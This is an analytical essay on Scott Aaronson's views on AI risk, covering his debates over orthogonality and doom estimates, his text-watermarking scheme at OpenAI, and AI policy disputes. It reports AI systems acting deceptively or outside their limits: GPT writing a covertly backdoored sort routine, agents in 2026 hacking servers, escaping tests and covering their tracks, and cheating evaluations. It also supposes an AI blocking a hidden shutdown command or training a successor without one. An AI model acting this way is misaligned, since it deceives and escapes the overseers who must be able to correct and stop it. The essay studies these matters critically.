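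Their most important disagreement was about timing. Kokotajlo guessed that an AI able to destroy the world with human help would come about a year before one that could do it alone, while Aaronson guessed decades. Much of the Reform position depends on this gap being long, because society could learn from smaller disasters over decades but not within a year. No AI has come close to destroying the world with or without help, but by the summer of 2026 AI agents were hacking into servers without being told to, which makes a gap of decades look too long.

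Aaronson's comparison with high school, where brains alone don't get you what you want, was also weak. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out that charisma comes from the mind too, and that an AI needn't have a nerd's personality. It could combine the talents of a scientist, a politician and a general.

In an interview published in April 2023, Aaronson told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, why he expected the danger to grow gradually. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently, in a way that a reader of the code wouldn't notice. GPT wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson thought GPT was about as good at deception as a preschooler, and he expected it to improve grade by grade, as it had at mathematics, while people watched. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity would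 probably be doomed if AI instead jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting. The example can't show that people would notice better attempts at deception, because they only catch the clumsy ones.

The labels got a mixed reception. In the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one reader thought they captured long-standing divisions, and another thought they would only encourage tribal warfare. On Aaronson's blog, Hyman Rosen liked the comparison with Judaism because he thought both branches believed in something that doesn't exist. A commenter called ultimaniacy argued that without a sudden takeoff and extinction by default, Reform alignment amounted to the ordinary advice to test a product before selling it. But Aaronson was worried about more than ordinary accidents. In the same thread, he gave humanity at least a one-in-six chance of going extinct within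 a century, and thought AI would probably play some part if it did.

That month he also lectured on the subject to a student club. His topics included the branches of the safety movement and the main approaches to aligning a powerful AI (Aaronson 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*). Olle Häggström rated this lecture above his own. When a commenter later told Häggström to judge arguments regardless of their source, Häggström named Aaronson as someone whose apparent confusions would make him suspect that he himself was confused.

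### Would a smarter AI have better goals?

In early 2023, Aaronson's rationalist friends kept asking him why he wasn't more frightened of AI. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* gives what he called an emotional answer. He wrote that a medieval peasant would understand the case for doom as saying that a stranger may soon be far smarter than us, so we should shackle or destroy it before it does anything. This reminded him of school bullies and people who persecute clever minorities, whom he had spent his life opposing. If it came to a war with an alien intelligence, he didn't know whose side he would be on, and he wanted to hear the alien's story first.

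A commenter called dankane objected that declining to build a dangerous AI is more like choosing not to have a child than like bullying one. Aaronson agreed that preventing nerds from existing was less bad than killing them, but thought both were bad. Dankane then asked whether he also blamed couples who decide not to have children. The bullying analogy explains Aaronson's feelings well, but it doesn't help predict what an AI would do.

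His main argument was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If it is true, a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about making paperclips, and would take the iron from our blood to make more. Aaronson accepted that such a mind could exist, but doubted that one would come about unless somebody worked hard to separate its intelligence from decent goals. He said he believed at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on "orthogonal", which means at right angles.

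His evidence was that education has made people better at getting what they want, but, he argued, has also improved what they want. He said it had widened their sympathies and helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He thought anyone who accepts orthogonality in practice has to give up the idea that knowledge makes people morally better. He also called the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis, because the more moral side attracted the better scientists and won.

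Readers offered counterexamples. Tom Bouely named Fritz Haber, the great chemist who developed poison gas for Germany, and the engineers whose rockets were built by slaves from concentration camps. Another reader, Noah, pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, on behalf of a dictator who purged intellectuals. Aaronson replied that kindness has nothing to do with intelligence or education, but that making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations is correlated with both.

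Yudkowsky's objection was stronger, because it holds even if Aaronson was right about people. All the evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and desires and, more recently, much of their culture. Thinking hard about their values may make them kinder because of where they start. A paperclip maximizer could think just as hard about its own goal and keep it. Yudkowsky said there are many "fixpoints of reflection", meaning sets of goals that their owner would still endorse after examining them.

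Aaronson answered that he was talking only about the minds people were likely to build. He expected these to resemble GPT, which learns what the world is like and what it ought to do "as part of the same package". He admitted that he was relying on evidence from humans, which he said was the only kind he had while introspecting and blogging. His analogies lowered his probability of disaster, but only to the point where he couldn't say whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or save it.

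This is a better argument than the one from education, because it concerns how companies train AI. But it leaves little of the original claim. If an AI behaves well because of its training, its intelligence isn't what makes it good, and a smarter AI with a flaw in its training may pursue the flawed goal more effectively.

In 2024, Aaronson tried a more general defence in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, suggesting that all thriving civilisations might agree on the Golden Rule, just as they agree that 5 is prime. Faggella, the host, expected a future AI's values to be as incomprehensible to us as ours are to a sea snail. Aaronson told his readers that he wasn't confident in his suggestion and only wanted it to be considered. Even if he is right, an AI could know the Golden Rule without following it.

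### Two per cent of what?

Shortly before the March 2023 post, Aaronson had introduced his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this, now his best-known number, for his estimate of the danger, and the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. But the two are independent, since someone could accept a large risk in principle and also believe that AI is perfectly safe.

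Bouely thought the figure "absolutely insane" and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. This makes the bargain better by offering long life as well as knowledge, but it doesn't account for everyone else who would have to take the bet. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people would kill 160 million on average. According to Aaronson, Mowshowitz, though much closer to the Orthodox camp, thought a Faust parameter of 2% was fine or even low, but didn't believe the real risk was that small.

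When pressed for an estimate in March 2023, Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the generative AI race would play "a central causal role" in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. By December, he was describing the 2% as his figure for only the classic paperclip-maximizer scenario. That is narrower than what he wrote in March, which would also cover terrorists who killed everyone with a virus that an AI had designed.

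Both times, he thought a catastrophe with AI among its causes was much more likely. His figures from November 2022 give a rough minimum. If the chance of extinction within a century is at least 1/6, and AI is more likely than not to play a part in it, then the chance of extinction with AI involved is at least 1/12, or about 8%. Counting catastrophes that leave some survivors would raise the total.

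The gap between 2% and 8% comes from his belief that AI will soon be involved in everything people do, including wars and failures to prevent pandemics. He compared asking whether AI caused such a catastrophe to asking whether Facebook's algorithm caused Donald Trump's victory in 2016. The algorithm may have been necessary, but it was far from the only cause. He imagined the Internet on humanity's last day as full of opinion pieces, one telling readers to blame capitalism instead of AI, and another asking whether a president, Kim Jong Un or "AdvisorBot-4" had decided to launch the missiles.

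In December he also revealed his "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He had taken the geometric mean of 50%, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends might, so that both groups would sneer at him equally:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%.

He was half joking, and the calculation uses no facts about AI. The result also depends heavily on the type of average. The ordinary mean of the same two opinions is about 25%. The geometric mean of the chances of survival, 50% and 99.9%, is 71%, which implies a 29% chance of doom.

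Aaronson's 2% estimate can show roughly where he stands among his friends, and that he thinks the danger is small but worth working on. It can't be checked like a weather forecast, because nobody would be left to score it after an extinction, and survival would be only about twice as likely if the risk were 2% as if it were 50%. It is also hard to compare with other people's estimates. Aaronson set no time limit, whereas Ernest Davis, who gave less than 1%, specified that AI had to be the primary cause of the apocalypse and that it had to happen within 200 years.

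So it was misleading when Daniel Bashir of The Gradient podcast titled a 2023 interview with Aaronson "Against AI Doomerism". Aaronson said in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his views were more complicated. A commenter called ExPhysProf claimed there that predictions about superhuman AI have no real evidence behind them, so disaster is as likely to follow from holding AI back as from building it. Aaronson replied that you can find "no evidence" for anything new if you define what counts as similar narrowly enough. People who thought powered flight was impossible knew about birds, but they didn't think birds counted. As a precedent for AI, he pointed out that humans had already displaced less intelligent species.

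### Five worlds and a new religion

Extinction was only one of the futures Aaronson considered. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Boaz Barak described five in "Five Worlds of AI". In AI-Fizzle, progress runs out. If it doesn't, civilisation may remain recognisable, for better (Futurama) or worse (AI-Dystopia), or AI may transform it completely, for better (Singularia) or worse (Paperclipalypse). Aaronson's (2023) slides *Reform AI Alignment*, which share a title with his earlier post, used two of these worlds to explain the feud between people in AI ethics, who feared AI-Dystopia, and people in alignment, who feared Paperclipalypse. He advised both to start wherever they could make progress.

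Aaronson made his most unusual proposal for preventing AI from destroying humanity in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (February 2024). He suggested teaching AIs a "religion" whose first commandment would be to value minds that can't be copied and so get only one chance. AIs would have to let such minds live in peace and defer to their wishes where possible. Anyone can copy an AI, restore it from a backup or make it try again, but he argued that people may be different. Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if a person's identity depends on the brain's molecular details, nobody can duplicate that person.

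Kosoy asked whether Aaronson would take everyone around him for soulless automata if it turned out that brains could be copied. He said he would change his speculations if evidence undermined them. She answered with a thought experiment in which an evil scientist secretly replaces the unknown quantum state in a baby's brain with one he has on record. The baby grows up, marries and has children, and nobody notices anything odd. The woman can now in principle be copied, but Kosoy argued that it would be absurd for her husband to stop treating her as a person. Aaronson had already admitted in his talk that human specialness is no defence against an AI that doesn't care about it, and that he wasn't sure his idea would help. It would work only if people could reliably give an AI a lasting value, which is the alignment problem itself.

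### "Probably correct to be terrified"

In May 2025 Aaronson discussed a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in a piece with the same title. He conceded that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the tests meant to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned, and that companies were racing each other and dropping their safety commitments. He thought any empirically minded person should be moving towards Yudkowsky's view, and he wished he had got there sooner.

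He still had two doubts from his Reform period, though he now recommended that everyone read the book. He didn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way that matters in practice. And in the book, an AI builds robot factories and releases nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within days, but a large part of him "still screams out" that there must be bottlenecks.

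That weekend he was due to debate orthogonality with Soares at LessOnline, a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley. The day before, he told a reader that, applied to humans, the thesis implies that a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong versions of the thesis, but thought the answer wasn't obvious. A reader also claimed to have refuted it by observing that curing disease and making paperclips both require a large industrial base. Aaronson replied that this was closer to instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same resources, which is another reason people fear them.

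Kokotajlo, who had criticized the Reform post in 2022, now wrote "Well said Scott!" But Paul Topping complained that "AI-takes-over-the-world junk" distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Aaronson answered that in 2015 reasonable people had said the same about chatbots that could write term papers and solve Olympiad problems. A commenter called matt replied that those people had been right, since ten years of worrying in advance had achieved little. Aaronson largely agreed, and added that Yudkowsky's warnings may have sped up AI development by drawing attention that helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. This is a fair criticism of the early warnings, but it doesn't make AI any less dangerous.

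In 2023, Aaronson wrote a long post explaining why he wasn't terrified of AI. Early in 2026, students at MIT asked him for an optimistic vision of the future. He told them in *My Optimistic Vision for 2050* that many of his friends were terrified of where AI would lead within 5, 10 or 20 years, and that they were "probably correct to be terrified". He said superintelligences might treat humans as humans treated the dodo, or might be like a god who finally answers people's prayers.

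In August Aaronson wrote that the AI systems then escaping from their tests and hacking into servers were doing exactly what people had ridiculed the rationalists for predicting. He took some comfort that nobody had died and no infrastructure had shut down. *Why I'm Scared About AI* (jefftk, 2026) reports that in one attack that summer, OpenAI models worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

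In the AXRP interview, Aaronson had said he would be more scared if an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the Internet or covered its tracks. The events of 2026 partly match this. He was reassured that the systems were only cheating on benchmarks, but that shouldn't be much comfort. Their developers hadn't wanted them to cheat either, and the paperclip maximizer in the usual story is also a machine that takes an assigned task too far.

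In the same August post he doubted that this was "literally our last year alive". In September he conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the century's main challenge, without predicting that everyone would die. He also cited his worries about misalignment as one reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. There is no known estimate from him of the chance of extinction between October and December 2026.

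## What he did and what he thinks should be done

Aaronson has taken back much of what he said about AI in 2008, but he still endorses one objection to Yudkowsky's warnings. He had asked what anyone wanted him to do about them, even if they were right. He thought people knew so little about a future superintelligence that anything they did would probably be useless or harmful. He repeated the objection in May 2025, along with his point that the early warnings may have sped up AI.

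The objection rests on Aaronson's view of how science works. In his 2022 lecture, he said that a field needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need some outside check to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory long before it had useful machines, and deep learning had plenty of data but almost no theory. AI alignment had neither, and he thought such a field could turn into something like a cult, where people work on whatever their leaders call important. This is a good reason for one scientist to choose another subject but a weaker reason for everyone to wait, since somebody has to do the early work of turning a concern into a research field. Aaronson credits much of that work to Paul Christiano, his former student, who left quantum computing for alignment years before Aaronson did.

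### Two years at OpenAI

The job grew out of an exchange in the comments on his blog, where readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that money wasn't the main issue, and that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had some unusual way of attacking. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious. Aaronson told Filan that he had wondered why they wanted a quantum theorist, and that he couldn't move to San Francisco with two young children and a wife who was also a professor in Austin. OpenAI offered to pay his salary and let him work from Texas.

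In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was joining the company for a year to study what complexity theory could contribute to alignment. He would keep 30% of his time for his quantum group. He thought GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had finally given safety researchers something to experiment on. He also noted that he had become hopeful about alignment research just as Yudkowsky was giving up on it.

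He expected some rationalists to sneer that he had waited until AI risk was a respectable subject, and he agreed that he had. In his defence, he said he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades while mainstream science opposed them, though he admitted that this argument might be self-serving. Others suspected that OpenAI only wanted to be able to point to his involvement. He said he couldn't prove them wrong and that people would have to judge him by his work.

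Aaronson's planned year at OpenAI became two. He belonged to the Superalignment team, which Leike led with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. By May 2024 both had resigned and OpenAI was splitting up the team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that his leave was due to end that summer anyway, and that he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. A commenter, John Schilling, asked why anybody in such a room would speak candidly to him. Aaronson replied that the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone there believed in building AI that benefits humanity, though they meant very different things by it. Even if that is true, it may not be very reassuring, because sincere people can also race each other. Aaronson thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives.

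### How the watermark works

His main project was a watermark for text. He got the idea in the summer of 2022, partly from trolls impersonating other people on his blog. Most misuses of GPT he could think of, from cheating on essays to mass-producing propaganda, depended on hiding that GPT had written the text. If people could detect its writing, all of these would become harder.

OpenAI had two obvious alternatives. It could keep a record of everything its models wrote and search it on request, but the results might reveal what other customers had been doing. Or it could train a second AI to recognise machine-made text, but existing tools of this kind had flagged parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. Such tools would also have to keep improving to stay accurate, because language models are trained to write like people.

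A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability, p, and a program outside the neural network then draws one of them at random. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities and changes only the draw. A function with a secret key takes the preceding few tokens together with a candidate and turns them into a number, r, between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can calculate them again later. The program then picks the candidate with the largest value of

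r<sup>1/p</sup>

Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the first gets r = 0.5, its value is about 0.46. The second token's r is raised to the tenth power, so it can still win, but only if its r is above about 0.93.

The rule picks each token exactly as often as the model intended. For a token with probability p, the chance that r<sup>1/p</sup> is below some number x is x<sup>p</sup>. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance that all of their values are below x is x<sup>1−p</sup>. The chance that our token wins with a value very close to x is therefore proportional to

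p x<sup>p−1</sup> × x<sup>1−p</sup> = p

This is the same for every x, and adding it up from x = 0 to x = 1 gives p. So the watermark doesn't make the writing worse, which surprised people when Aaronson explained it. One drawback is that the same prompt always gets the same answer, unless the program mixes in some true randomness, which weakens the signal.

To check a text, someone with the key computes r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). They don't need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In ordinary text the r's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each token scores 1 on average, with a variance of 1. In watermarked text the tokens tend to have high r's, so they score higher.

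If the model always had two equally likely tokens to choose from, it would take the one with the higher r each time. The higher of two such scores averages 1.5, so a watermarked text of 400 tokens would score about 600. Ordinary text of the same length scores about 400, with a standard deviation of about 20. A score of 600 is ten standard deviations above that average, which is too high to be luck.

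A token that was certain carries no signal, because the model would have picked it whatever its r was. A list of the first 200 prime numbers therefore can't be watermarked, except perhaps in the spacing. William Gasarch pointed out that testimonials and Oscar speeches all sound alike too, and Aaronson agreed that text can't be watermarked where there is no real choice of words. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows with 1/δ<sup>2</sup> × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (how uncertain the model is about what comes next) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, but cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

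The mark survives small edits, since changing one word affects only the few scores that depend on it. More thorough rewriting weakens the mark and can remove it. The key has to stay secret, or people could adjust a text until it no longer showed the mark, or forge the mark to make it look as if OpenAI's model had written something vile. Aaronson wanted a version that anyone could check but only OpenAI could insert, but he didn't know how to build one.

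### What became of it

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that by November 2022 could recognise GPT's writing from a few hundred tokens. After Aaronson's lecture that month, a student asked if he could delay the release until May 2026, by which time the student would have graduated.

In his last months at OpenAI, Aaronson was still trying to get the watermark released, encouraged by new interest from other companies and from legislators in the United States and Europe. He reported in *Theory and AI Alignment* in December 2025 that OpenAI had never deployed it. Among other things, the company feared that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. That fear is reasonable for a company acting alone, and it suggests that text watermarks won't spread far unless all the big providers adopt them together. Even that wouldn't cover models that people can download,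 because the scheme is a wrapper around the network and Aaronson didn't know how to build it into the network itself.

Google went further and published a method for watermarking the text of models such as Gemini in October 2024, according to Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Aaronson considers the system, SynthID, extremely similar to his own. But people have to apply to use the detector, and he complained that Google was stingy with access. It was therefore little help to the colleagues who kept begging him for a way to catch cheating.

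The theory of watermarking has had more success than the product. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) cover a later scheme with a similar logarithmic score, along with codes that let a watermark survive changes to a constant fraction of the text's bits. Aaronson thinks the most interesting open question is whether a watermark could be put in the ideas instead of the words, so that it survives paraphrase.

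In May 2026, several prizewinning stories in the Commonwealth short fiction contest showed overwhelming signs of AI authorship. The foundation behind the prize forbade the use of AI but kept relying on authors' word that they had not used it. Aaronson remarked ironically that "someone should really get on that problem" of detecting such text automatically.

### Off switches, Minesweeper and proofs

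Aaronson's 2022 lecture described other projects, which have mostly led to better questions. The boldest was a cryptographic off switch. A clever AI might disable any off switch it knew about. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to hide a backdoor in certain simple neural networks, so that a secret input triggers behaviour nobody could find by inspecting the network. Aaronson proposed using this technique, which most people saw as a threat, to hide a shutdown command that even the AI couldn't find.

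By late 2025 he saw two difficulties. Other researchers had found technical problems in the original paper, and an AI could defeat a backdoor without finding it. The AI could block any shutdown command it was about to obey, or train a successor without the backdoor, though it would then have to align that successor with its own goals. Aaronson now asks how to define a backdoor that an AI could remove only by damaging abilities it wants to keep.

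He also wanted a theory of learning in environments where a wrong move can kill you. He called this kind of learning "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game. When he first mentioned the idea, a commenter named Vanessa told him that even approximating the best long-term strategy is NP-hard in dangerous environments but feasible in safe ones. He left the project out when he reviewed his alignment work in 2025.

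OpenAI's safety team was most excited about interactive proofs. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak but honest checker can question a far more powerful, untrustworthy prover and catch its lies. The team hoped people could check a superhuman AI the same way. But the theorems apply only to exact mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into one. Aaronson suggested that working out how to do that might be 90% of the problem. In their weekly calls, Sutskever used to ask him for the mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it.

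After OpenAI, he won a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. One problem the group studies comes from Christiano. A neural network reads 2n bits and produces n numbers, and an output of all negative numbers counts as a catastrophe. If the network is random, each input has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of causing the catastrophe. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs, so about 2<sup>n</sup> of them should cause it. A random network is extremely unlikely to have no such input, and Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has none, there must be a short, checkable explanation. Aaronson doubts this, because he thinks a network could be safe for reasons nobody can untangle. He and a student, John Dunbar, haven't settled the question, but they have worked out which kinds of random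 network it makes sense to ask it about.

Aaronson admitted in 2025 that he still had no systematic answer to what a theorist can do for alignment. Nearly all the progress had come from trying things out, and he feared that methods found this way would fail against a superintelligence. His old question has become easier to answer since 2008, but more for experimenters than for theorists like him.

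### When to slow down

In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and wanted a complete shutdown, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, and put four questions to the signatories:

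1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press or the Internet?
2. Why six months?
3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been mocking GPT as a stochastic parrot until the week before?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's camp could answer all four questions. They could say that AI is unlike other technologies because it could become to us what we are to orangutans, that a six-month pause is too short but better than nothing, and that it will be safe to resume when people can explain mathematically why an AI won't do harm. They had also never called GPT-4 unimpressive. He didn't understand why people who ridiculed both GPT and the predictions of doom had signed the letter anyway. A friend told him that he had signed because each new model made his safety papers obsolete, and Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough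 to get a paper into a conference.

The fourth question shows that some signatories were inconsistent, but it has little bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. Aaronson didn't sign because he could imagine GPT-5 leading either to disaster or to rescue, and didn't see why disaster was a thousand times more likely. A reader named Pat replied that even odds would be enough to justify stopping. Aaronson thought the odds were much better than even. But his estimate of the risk that month, about 2%, was roughly the highest he said he might accept, which left him little room for error.

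He did say that one major tragedy caused by a generative AI might change his mind. Alexis Hunt, another commenter, thought this put too much weight on tragedies and not enough on statistics, because AI would probably do most of its harm in ways nobody could trace to it case by case. Hunt wanted an 18-month pause so that governments could write rules.

Aaronson gave Filan a better test, in which researchers could agree in advance on what level of ability would be dangerous, measure each new model, and "slam the brakes" if the trend was heading there. Anyone in business or government could follow that argument. He suggested open mathematical problems as one possible measure, including Erdős's problems, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. AI has since solved many open problems, but he didn't name a score at which to stop, so nobody can say whether it has passed his test.

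The failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 made him more doubtful that a pause would come from inside the industry. He concluded that "bad vibes" about a company would never be enough for safety advocates to win one, and that they would need dramatic evidence from real life or a controlled experiment. He therefore came to place more value on research that tests models for dangerous abilities.

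By May 2025 Aaronson wanted governments to be more cautious about AI, and citizens to push them if they weren't. He asked for modest measures, such as safety and transparency rules and more alignment research. When a reader said that most people might welcome a quick death by AI, given the state of the world, Aaronson compared this to refusing to deflect an asteroid. He said he had two children and owed it to them not to give up without a fight.

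### The government against Anthropic

The following year, the US government did intervene in AI, but not as he had hoped. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without a human making the decision. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign companies, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026).

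In *Anthropic*, Aaronson urged every other AI company to stand behind Anthropic. A commenter called Manta objected that elected representatives, not the heads of AI companies, should decide how the government uses AI. In *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, Aaronson did not object to the Pentagon cancelling the contract and hiring someone else, but he did object to its trying to destroy a company for saying no. This distinction answers Manta's objection, because a government can choose its own weapons without punishing the firms that won't supply them. The Pentagon had also threatened to take over Anthropic's technology by law, so it was claiming that the same model was too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

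Aaronson also criticized OpenAI. Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits, but hours after the government acted, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Most of the contracts were secret, but Aaronson relayed the experts' best guess that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and would leave the courts to decide what that meant. He reminded his audience that some people already thought Altman said responsible things while doing whatever brought in the most money.

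In June the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's new model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw it days after its release. Even Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use it. Aaronson said the controls were impossible to enforce. He thought OpenAI's best model could almost certainly do anything dangerous that Fable could, yet OpenAI faced no export controls. He called the result the worst of all worlds, because the country was still racing to build dangerous AI while driving away the researchers it needed to win.

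His position is consistent, since he had asked for rules that apply to everyone and this was an attack on one company. But it exposes a problem with his 2025 advice that governments take more control of AI, because he thought this government couldn't be trusted with unlimited power over it.

### What he asks of his colleagues, and the charge that he is a shill

After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Aaronson agreed with critics that it contained no clear request, but after some thought he endorsed it because he too wanted to preserve a community of people who understand mathematics and care why it is true. He didn't expect mathematicians to keep AI out of their field, and thought there would be at most a tiny market for "certified organic theorems".

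In the same post, he urged mathematical researchers who wanted to confront what was coming to move into alignment, as dozens of their colleagues had. He gave the example of Mike Winer, a physicist who had left academic research for Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The post didn't call for a pause, though it described much of the evidence he had once said might persuade him to support one.

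When Aaronson wrote about AI's mathematical results in May 2026, persistent commenters called him a shameless shill for the AI companies, as well as their dupe, and dismissed his public criticism of the companies as a smokescreen. Aaronson replied that friends and colleagues were becoming millionaires or even billionaires from startup equity, and that he had scrupulously avoided taking any. His biggest reason was to stay neutral as a blogger. He joked that he was "kind of a moron", judging by the comments he got in return.

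His reply addresses the charge of greed, though OpenAI did pay his salary for two years. It doesn't address Seth Finkelstein's 2024 suggestion that companies like OpenAI use sincere believers in AI risk as "Useful Idiots", because a company doesn't need to give such people shares to use them. What he has written since leaving OpenAI, including his account of why it shelved his watermark and his criticism of its deal with the Pentagon, is better evidence of his independence.
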